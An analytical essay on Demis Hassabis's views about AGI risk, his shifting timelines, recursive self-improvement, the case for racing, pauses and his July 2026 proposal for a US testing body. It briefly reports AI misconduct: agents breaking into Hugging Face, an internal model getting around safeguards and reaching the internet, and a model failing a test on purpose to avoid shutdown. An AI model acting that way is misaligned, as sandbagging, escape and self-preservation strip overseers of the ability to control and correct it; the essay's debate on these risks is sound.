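When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or only in unlikely cases, Hassabis answered that "the risks are unknown" and that the right answer was probably somewhere in the middle. He thought there was "still significant risk". That seems to rule out a negligible figure, but many people would also call a one in a thousand chance of extinction significant. The middle is unclear too, because it depends on how it is calculated. The midpoint between 0.1 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent by simple averaging, but about 1.4 per cent if it has to be as many times larger than the low figure as it is smaller than the high one. In the example above, the delay is worthwhile at 10 per cent but not at 1.4 per cent.

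Hassabis refuses to give a number because famous researchers disagree about the risk, which he told Perrigo shows that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that the world after AGI would be "uncharted territory". No one has built an AGI before, so there are no past cases to count, and a figure such as 12 per cent suggests a precision that nobody has. People who quote a P(doom) also often mean different things by it. Some count only extinction, others any permanent takeover, and some assume that AGI arrives while others allow for the chance that it never does.

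These are good reasons not to give a precise figure, but a person can be very unsure and still say whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in five. Hassabis gives rough odds on timing, though AGI has no past cases either. He told Perrigo that its arrival was "like a probability distribution", and in January 2026 he gave it even odds of arriving by the end of the decade. He could reply that forecasters of AI progress can extend trends such as growth in computing power, while no similar trend exists for whether people will keep control. That difference would justify a much wider range for the danger than for the date, but not a refusal to give any range.

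Hassabis also told Perrigo in April 2025 that there was some evidence keeping control might be "a little bit easier" than the most pessimistic people had thought. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against that, though a single incident should not change anyone's estimate much.

### When he expects AGI

Hassabis told 60 Minutes and TIME in April 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and he gave Axios the same range that December. At Davos in January 2026 he discussed the date with Amodei, who expected systems at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) describes Hassabis as the more cautious of the two. Early that year he shortened his range to three to five years, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In May he gave Axios a date of around 2030, possibly sooner, as *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind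 CEO* (2026) reports. By October he was telling *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could be two to three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

| Date | Interview | Forecast | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TIME | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| December 2025 | Axios | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | 24matins |
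| January 2026 | Davos | 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by 2030 | Digital Watch |
| Early 2026 | Not named | Three to five years | 2029–2031 | 程 |
| May 2026 | Axios | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 or sooner | 2029–2030 | *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* |
| By July 2026 | Semafor | Two to five years | 2028–2031 | The AI Corner |
| October 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | 24matins |

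Part of the change is only the passing of time. A forecast of five to ten years made in April 2025 would, if unchanged, have become three and a half to eight and a half years by October 2026. But the earliest date Hassabis gives for AGI is also about two years earlier than it was, and the latest is about six years earlier. He always thought AGI might come around 2030, but he has mostly given up the possibility that it would take until the mid-2030s.

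The trend is also less steady than it looks in the table. In a podcast interview in January 2025, three months before 60 Minutes, Hassabis said that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030. By October 2026 he had returned to almost the same dates. Because his range lengthened and then shortened again within two years, it is best treated as a rough impression, too imprecise for plans that depend on the difference between 2028 and 2030.

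A forecast can also shorten because the forecaster has loosened the definition of AGI. In the TIME interview, Hassabis said there had been "a lot of watering down" of the definition by others, in some cases to raise money. His own has stayed much the same. In April 2025 he required "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" and applied his general relativity test. He expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, fairly soon, but didn't think that would be enough to qualify as AGI. In December his definition still included invention and creativity. 程 reports that in October 2026 Hassabis still required the full range of human cognition and original thought, and regarded high scores on the industry's standard tests as improvements on narrow tasks.

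The details of the relativity test did change. In a version that 程 dates to February 2026, the AI receives only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect. This is probably an easier target than general relativity, which took Einstein another decade, although the AI would have to make several discoveries instead of one. Both versions test the same ability, so the shorter forecast seems to reflect a real change in how fast he expects progress to be.

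The high bar also explains some of his disagreements. Greg Brockman of OpenAI announced in September 2026 that humanity had entered the age of AGI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said the same month that he thought AGI was already here. Hassabis can accept their account of what current systems do and still deny that those systems are AGI.

Why the date has moved closer is less clear. In December 2025 he thought AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Existing systems could not keep learning after their training or plan well over long periods, and they were "jagged", expert in some subjects but prone to surprising failures in others. In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. 24matins attributes his new confidence partly to progress in autonomous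 agents, which he has called a rehearsal for AGI. But better agents are not the missing breakthroughs. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so a range as narrow as two to three years looks overconfident unless Hassabis thinks researchers have already found most of what they need.

He has also said that he deliberately uses a more urgent tone to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. That is a reason to give his numbers more weight than his most vivid phrases, though it doesn't mean he exaggerates the dates. At Stanford in June 2026 he said that people would look back in ten years and realise that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The singularity is a supposed point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow or predict. Axios' *AI's architects say the next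 era of human history is here* (2026) repeated the phrase in August but left out the ten years of hindsight, which made it sound more like an announcement. Neither version gives a date, and the singularity could still be far off in both.

Hassabis told Perrigo that researchers had to work out how large the danger was and then deal with it "ahead of time", but his shorter forecast leaves them less time to do so. In April 2025 he gave them five to ten years. On his latest forecast they have until 2028 or 2029, and he still says that no one knows the size of the risk. His writing has also become more urgent. In July 2026 he called for action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

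### AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement could bring AGI sooner and make loss of control more likely. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Hassabis discussed it with Hoffman in November 2026. According to 新浪网, he said that systems can improve themselves at mathematics, coding and games because answers in those fields can be clearly checked. A system makes many attempts, an automatic check picks out the ones that worked, and the system trains on those. DeepMind's Go programs improved in a similar way, by playing against themselves.

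Hassabis worried about a closed loop of AI development, in which no human reviews the results of one round before the next begins. He thought development might then go too fast for anyone to control and produce an intelligence that people would struggle to understand.

This worry is more serious because a computer can confirm that a program runs or that a new model scores higher on a test, but can't easily tell a model with good values from one that only appears to have them. An automatic loop therefore selects for ability in every round but may never select for good values. Human reviewers are an imperfect check on values, but a closed loop would leave only other AI systems to do the checking, and those may have the same faults.

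Two weeks after 新浪网 published its summary, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a much more cheerful account of self-improvement. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times the lab's latest advances and faster releases were due to progress in this area. That is sooner than Hassabis expected in April 2025, when he told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away".

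The two men may not be contradicting each other. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that contributes to its successors, and people can still review what it contributes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said in 2026 that "we are not there yet". A lab could also keep people in the loop and still make progress, because self-improvement is one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein (2026) lists in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from Google DeepMind. The others are larger models, new technical paradigms and better coordination between agents.

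But a lab could also close the loop without deciding to. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has eight times as much to read. They can take longer, which slows the lab down while its rivals carry on, or they can read less carefully or let an AI do the reviewing. The last two are easier, and each step looks harmless when the previous model has behaved well. The company could still report that humans review everything long after those humans had stopped understanding what they approved.

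## His case for continuing to build AGI, and the objections

Hassabis believes that AGI could be catastrophic and could arrive within a few years, and he still wants people to build it. He has given his reasons piecemeal, but together they make roughly this argument:

1. AGI could bring very large benefits in medicine, energy and climate, and humanity needs them. Hassabis said this to TIME in April 2025.
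2. If careful developers stop, someone else will build AGI anyway. This is an inference. The nearest remark is from Davos in January 2026, when he said a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees".
3. It is better to have careful groups at the front of the field than careless ones. This is also an inference, from his defence of Google as a company that deserves trust, in the same Davos interview.
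4. Researchers can work out how to control AGI if they have time and real systems to study. He has stated this only in part. In April 2025 he told TIME that control might turn out to be easier than expected as the systems developed.

Hassabis concludes that careful groups should keep building AGI. He was talking about Google's business when he said "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), although the remark sounds like the second premise of his argument.

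### "We need the cavalry today"

When Perrigo asked for the best case, Hassabis described a world ten or more years away in which AI had helped to cure perhaps all diseases and develop new sources of energy. He compared AI to the cavalry, which he thought society needed now, and said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming.

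His account of abundance starts with energy. If AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, he argued, energy would be clean and cost "basically zero". Dry countries could then run as many desalination plants as they needed, and companies could make rocket fuel from sea water and mine asteroids, though he acknowledged that the infrastructure in space would take decades. The claim about price is doubtful. AI could make energy much cheaper without bringing its price near zero, because someone would still have to pay for solar panels, land and wires, and a fusion plant would be a large and complicated machine.

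He told Perrigo that only more technology would solve climate change, because he did not expect people to act together quickly enough. This is awkward for him, since his remedy for the dangers of AI requires companies and countries to act together even faster. He could reply that AI is an easier case because far fewer people would have to agree. Almost everyone burns fuel, but only a few companies in a few countries can train the most capable models.

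Critics of the race to AGI can share all these hopes and still ask why fulfilling them requires AGI. AlphaFold is a narrow system, and so was the one DeepMind and Swiss researchers used to control the plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor in 2022.

The best reply is that a narrow tool is useful only after people have chosen the problem, collected the data and defined what counts as a right answer, and for most diseases nobody has done all three. A system that could think of its own hypotheses might do some of that work in every field at once, in which case AGI would bring benefits that a collection of tools like AlphaFold would not.

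But this only shows that AGI would be worth having at some point. The practical choice is between having it soon and having it later, with narrow tools and today's general models in the meantime. Cavalry that arrives late is useless because the battle is over, but AGI that arrived late would still be useful against disease and climate change. Each year of delay would lead to more deaths, possibly millions, but AGI could still help everyone who was alive when it came. A catastrophe could also end the benefits.

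### "Someone will build it"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Google's AGI lab in 2015 was Hassabis's DeepMind, so he was a large part of what worried them. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Each of these groups could truthfully say that others would go ahead without it, and each became another developer that its rivals could cite as a reason to continue.

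The people who say that someone will build AGI have done a good deal to make that true, but that doesn't make them wrong. If Google closed DeepMind tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies would carry on. In a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

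The premise that "someone will build it" is weaker than it looks, though. It removes a careful developer's reason to stop only if others would build AGI just as soon, not merely eventually. Hassabis's own view of China suggests that they would take longer. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, he put the Chinese companies perhaps six months behind the frontier. But he also said that they had yet to show they could innovate beyond it, and that DeepSeek had relied partly on the outputs of Western models, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). If he was right, a halt by all the Western labs would have slowed the Chinese companies too, and so delayed AGI by more than six months, though nobody can say by how much. The Chinese companies may also have become more original since.

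### How careful Google has been

Bloomberg's Emily Chang pressed Hassabis on why people should trust Google. According to Stellar Moments, he pointed to the company's origins as a PhD project, its scientific culture and a board that includes John Hennessy, a Turing Award winner, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate. These are good reasons to think the board would understand a warning, but they are not evidence that it would give up revenue because of one. What companies have done is better evidence of that. Every frontier lab has some similar reason to think itself the responsible one. OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful.

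When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise about weapons as a condition of the sale. Google made a second promise publicly in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, another Google executive.

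"Nothing's changed about our principles," he told Perrigo that spring. He said the fundamental principle had always been that a project's benefits had to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". That understates the change, because a company that weighs benefits can approve any contract it finds beneficial enough, including those a ban would have ruled out in advance.

There is a respectable case for the new policy. Besides the threats to democracy and the spread of open models, Hassabis cited areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought DeepMind had "a moral duty" to help. Someone who agreed with all of this could still worry about how the promise ended. It was abandoned as the world became more dangerous and competitors grew stronger, and a promise to hold back a dangerous AGI would have to be kept under those same conditions. The new policy has not been limited to defence,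 either. By the summer of 2026 Alex Turner had resigned from DeepMind and described his failed attempt to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

The second case is about safety reporting. At an international summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about testing and openness. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests, and a short report followed about three weeks later. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that on 29 August a group of 60 British lawmakers accused the company, in an open letter to Hassabis, of breaking its commitments. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, wants a halt to frontier development and now lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories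 in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned there of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards" if companies treat such promises as optional.

Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Whether it broke them is arguable, because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, but Google did release Gemini 2.5 Pro before reporting on its safety. Late reporting is less serious than late testing, and Google may have tested the model thoroughly before anyone outside the company could use it. But outsiders had no way of knowing whether it had, and people who trust a careful company to build AGI first need to be able to check how it behaves.

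The premise requires only that Google be more careful than the companies that would take its place, and Google does better by that standard. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* compared Hassabis, Altman and Amodei in January 2026 and preferred Hassabis, largely because he has long wanted international cooperation, while Amodei wants democracies to gain a lasting advantage over China. It is reasonable to think that Google is one of the more careful companies, but much less clear that it is careful enough.

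### Whether there will be time

A lead is useful to a careful developer mainly because it gives the developer time. A company six months ahead can stop for up to six months to study its newest system without losing its place. But the argument also depends on the premise that rivals will build AGI as fast as they can. If that is true, a careful group has to keep up with them to stay in front, and then it doesn't have the time that its safety research needs.

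Google did not clearly have a lead to give up. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The fourth premise is that researchers can make AGI safe if they have enough time, but Hassabis has more or less conceded that at present they don't. In an essay that July, according to Semafor, he wrote that people were not giving themselves "the time and space" to get AI right.

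Hinton doubts that time would be enough. In October 2023 he told Scott Pelley on 60 Minutes that he could see no path that guarantees safety. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, once spent two hours in Hinton's kitchen trying to talk him out of this pessimism. In The Progress Network's podcast interview *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby recalled arguing that people want to survive because they evolved to, and that machines did not evolve. Hinton agreed, but said people would give machines that instinct themselves. If a country feared that an enemy's AI would attack its own, no human could respond fast enough. The country would have to give its AI the goal of surviving, by telling it to detect attacks, defend itself and strike back if necessary.

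Mallaby found this convincing. It is a good argument that some AI systems will have reasons to protect themselves, but resisting an enemy is different from resisting one's own operators. Developers would try to train a system to do the first and never the second. Nobody can yet guarantee that it would learn that distinction rather than a more general habit of staying switched on. Mallaby mentioned experiments in which testers told a model that it would be switched off if it passed a test, and the model failed on purpose.

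Hassabis has a more hopeful picture of what clever machines might want. According to Mallaby, he took it partly from Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines have their own politics and games and leave humans alone because they are too busy with one another. Such a future is possible, but the novels don't explain how to build real machines that would behave that way.

A better defence is that a guarantee is too much to ask for, since nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash. Amodei made a similar point in November 2026, when he wrote that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This is a fair answer to Hinton, but it is harder for Hassabis to use. Engineers know that flying is safe enough because they can count the crashes. Hassabis says that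 nobody can yet quantify the risk from AGI, but also that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Without at least a rough estimate of the risk, he can't show that building AGI meets his own standard.

His case for studying real systems is stronger. Nobody in 2010 could have observed hundreds of AI agents organising an attack on a message board, and researchers who had refused to build such agents would know less about how they fail. But people can learn only from failures they survive. Hassabis told Perrigo that dealing with the risk after the fact "could be extremely risky", so at some point developers have to stop building and work with what they have already learned. Some of them think that point has come. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal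 models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### What Hassabis and Google stand to gain

Google profits if the public accepts this argument. The premises could still be true, but listeners can't easily check what Hassabis says about his rivals' intentions or his own company's care, and Google's interest is a reason to want independent confirmation. Whether employees can be credible witnesses at all is a wider question that also concerns former employees.

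Money does not seem to drive Hassabis. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook to sell to Google. He told Perrigo that he was primarily a scientist, and an entrepreneur mostly because companies are "the fastest way to do things". Mallaby, who first asked him for access in 2022, describes a man with a mission. Before their first dinner, Hassabis told him to read *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a small, brilliant boy who saves humanity from aliens. At dinner Hassabis said that he identified with the boy and stayed up until four in the morning thinking about the future with AI. In Mallaby's half-joking summary, Hassabis thinks Newton and Feynman failed to understand the full nature of reality, and he is inventing AI to do better.

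This makes him more trustworthy in one way, because he is unlikely to cut corners for a bonus. But it also makes him less trustworthy, because he has wanted to build AGI since long before there was a race and would presumably want to build it even if nobody else did. He should therefore be especially suspicious of an argument that he has no choice. *Ender's Game* is also a strange choice for him, because Ender destroys the aliens while he believes he is only playing a training game, and learns afterwards that it was real.

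Mallaby's earlier biography of Alan Greenspan, *The Man Who Knew*, describes a central banker who understood the dangers of finance but did not prevent the crash of 2008. The podcast discussed whether Hassabis might likewise understand the danger of AGI and fail to prevent it. The comparison is only suggestive, but it counters a common defence of Hassabis, that someone so worried about the danger must be the right person to handle it.

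### A pause that everyone joined

In the Davos interview, Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other AI company in the world were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. He returned to his old idea of a CERN for AI, which would include philosophers and economists as well as scientists. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" to some basic standards, as quoted by Nonzero.

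He had been moving toward this position all month. Before he left for Davos, in a discussion of how memory chip shortages were holding AI back, he told Semafor that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, he said on a Davos panel with Amodei that "a slightly slower pace" might help society get this right, and Amodei agreed.

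Hassabis told Chang he would rather stop if the other labs did. Nonzero rightly pointed out that supporting a universal pause is easy when nobody expects one, but his answer is still informative. Transformer described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing even when everyone else has stopped, so an agreement needs punishments to hold it together. If Hassabis and his rivals all mean that they would rather stop, their problem is closer to a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate but nobody wants to be the only one who does. An agreement would then depend mainly on proof that the others have stopped. However, a lab that intended to cheat would give the same answer Hassabis did.

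His answer is consistent with his refusal to sign the 2023 pause letter. That letter also called on every lab to stop, but he argued that only the willing labs would have complied. He has also objected that chips would keep improving during a pause, so that when it ended, many more people could afford to train a powerful model, and the race would be among strangers instead of a few leaders who know one another. This is a serious objection to a pause that simply expires, but a much weaker one to a pause that ends with rules about who may train which models, or that also limits chips.

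The claim that a smaller pause is "no use" goes too far. Slowing the whole field requires other developers to pause too, but a single developer can pause to make its own next model safer, which removes some danger even if every rival carries on. A pause could also cover several companies without covering the whole world. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's own larger plan puts international coordination first. Since most of the leading labs are American, US rules would cover much of the frontier.

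In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories ranged from scientists to faith leaders (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Hassabis apparently did not sign.

The ban would apply to superintelligence and not to AGI, so Hassabis could in principle support it and still work towards AGI. But while experts disagree about the risk, he wants researchers to study it as the systems develop, whereas under the October statement that disagreement would be enough to keep the ban in place.

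By the following summer, people inside the labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to make a pause possible. They did not want an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan, among the signatories, but does not mention Hassabis. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition with official statements, according to SmarterX. Earlier that month, Hassabis had published his own plan for an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if tests revealed a serious danger.

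### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of Google's rivals have now delayed training without waiting for a global agreement. OpenAI held back its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lotz reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

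These delays do little to slow the field as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and companies had to use the extra time to introduce serious controls. Amodei seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough, since he also suggested that Congress could impose a wait of 60 to 90 days and give the government power to block training.

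Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They argued that even if a system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and they asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of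 saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a lab that had to prove its safeguards before each step might be stuck for years. But it is hard to see who would stop a lab that judged its own proof good enough.

Hassabis instead endorsed, on social media, a statement made that day by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that humans must always remain in control of AI. He wrote that human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology were essential, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). He looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. In September he had also welcomed an earlier essay by Amodei on slowing down, saying that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic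 CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

VandeHei and Allen list no delay or waiting period at Google like Anthropic's. Hassabis may no longer have the power to order one, because Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the lab since August, but as its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist he could ask for one in public. A six-week delay would not need worldwide agreement, and Anthropic, which has far less money than Google, decided it could afford one.

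## What he asks of governments and rival companies

Hassabis asks companies and governments to act together, rather than asking any one company, including his own, to slow down alone. Since 2023 he has suggested several institutions for doing this, from an international laboratory to an American standards body, all meant to stop the race to the bottom on safety.

### The race as a two-company game

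In May 2026 Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Hassabis on stage whether AI labs should still regulate themselves. Hassabis replied that nobody wants a catastrophe, but that the labs are "in a prisoners' dilemma" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Making a system safer takes longer than "just putting it out there", so a company that skips the extra work gains an advantage.

A game with two companies shows what he means. Each company decides whether to be careful with its next model or rush it out. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B, on an invented scale.

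| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather have 3 each than 1 each. But if B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. A therefore rushes in either case, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each.

One company's restraint doesn't fix this. If both are rushing and only A becomes careful, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0, while B's rises from 1 to 4 and B has no reason to stop.

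A regulator could fix this by taking 2 points from any company that rushed. Rushing would then earn 2 points against a careful rival, where being careful earns 3, and −1 against a rushing rival, where being careful earns 0. Both companies would therefore choose to be careful. No company can impose such a penalty on its rivals, so in this version of the game a government would have to do it.

A milder remedy is enough if the race is a stag hunt, in which rushing alone is less attractive than the table assumes. It might be worth 2 instead of 4, for example, because a catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it. If A thinks B has a probability *p* of being careful, then being careful is worth 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half, so good evidence that B will be careful can be enough to persuade A to do the same.

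Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how likely they think disaster is. Suppose that each lab gets 3 if both are careful, and that rushing alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong and −6 if it leads to a catastrophe, which has probability *q*. Rushing alone is then worth 4 − 10*q* on average, which is less than 3 once *q* is more than 10 per cent. A chief executive who puts the risk at 20 per cent would rather be careful if the rival is careful too, but one who puts it at 1 per cent would still rush. Hassabis calls the labs' problem a prisoner's dilemma, but his estimate of the risk, "non-zero", doesn't show whether he would be tempted to rush himself.

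At Stanford he described a second race, between the United States and China, besides the one between companies. That makes the remedy harder, because an American regulator can penalise American companies but not the Chinese government.

### One laboratory for the whole world

His most ambitious idea is an international research effort modelled on CERN, where governments jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The best researchers would build AGI together, criticising one another's ideas and understanding each step before taking the next, and they would have no rivals to race if theirs were the only such project.

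He told Levin that AGI might then arrive ten years later. He didn't think people would have to wait that long for the benefits, because researchers could "break off bits of that" and turn them into specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds". He argues for building AGI by saying that society needs the cavalry today, so it is a large concession to accept that narrower tools could start curing diseases while AGI took another decade.

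By then he was saying he would have built the laboratory if he "could have waved a magic wand". Chatbots had turned the research into a valuable product that companies could improve with more engineering and more money. CERN has never had this problem, because nobody makes much money from a particle accelerator. An AGI laboratory would have to outspend the companies, or governments would have to stop the companies from doing the same work.

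Early in 2025 Hassabis suggested pairing the laboratory with two other bodies. One, an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would watch for unsafe projects. The other, something like the United Nations, would give many countries a say in how people use the systems. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

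The comparison works better for training an AI model than for using one. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so inspectors would have something to look for, as they do with uranium. Once a model exists, someone can copy it onto a few hard drives, so inspectors would have to act before or during training.

### Paris, Davos and New Delhi

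All this requires states to cooperate, and Hassabis doubts that they will. During the Paris summit in February 2025, he told Axios that agreeing on international rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to come together, "hopefully, in time".

At Davos the following January he made a smaller request, for minimum standards that a system would have to meet before anyone deployed it. Countries could keep their own labs and keep competing, and would only have to agree on the tests. He did not say what those tests would be or who would punish a country that ignored them.

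At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis told the BBC that he wanted smart regulation aimed at the real risks, while the American delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether. He was struck by how popular AI was with young Indians. He told the Stanford audience that they saw a chance to use the same tools as people in Silicon Valley. A government whose voters feel that way is unlikely to rush to sign rules that might delay those tools.

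He also called for "smart regulation" in his answer to Levin. He urgently wanted "some form of government involvement", but thought ordinary rule-making was too slow. Rules written two years earlier, he said, would by now be "almost certainly the wrong thing". He knew the leading scientists wouldn't agree on even a short list of checks. He therefore thought regulation had to be light, quick to change and "probably informed by the leading labs", because they see problems first. He did not say who would regulate or what powers they would have, but promised to say more later in the year.

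The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported that he argued for more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years. In the same talk he said he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, so coordination on that schedule could come after AGI. The transcript, in which he says the race has to change "urgently", is the better guide to what he wanted.

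### The standards body he proposed in July 2026

On 14 July he published the plan. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a body that would test frontier models. His model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The new body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting scores on a group of benchmarks, and its powers would grow in stages:

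1. **At first, testing is voluntary.** Labs share their models with the body for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
2. **Once the tests are "effective and robust", they become compulsory.** A frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the American market. This could apply to models from any country, including those that anyone can download.
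3. **If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown** among the frontier labs.

The first stage helps companies that would be careful if they knew others were, because it lets them see what the others are doing. Restraining a company that would rush anyway takes the second stage, in which a lab that skips the tests loses access to the American market. FINRA works because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm it expels is out of business. Until the second stage, Hassabis's body would be funded the way FINRA is but would lack its power, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to grant that power.

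Fortune (2026) reported that labs would hand over their models at least 30 days before launch, but the essay makes 30 days the maximum. A lab that handed over its model a week before launch would comply with that wording. A week may be enough to run prepared tests, but it is hardly enough to investigate a strange result.

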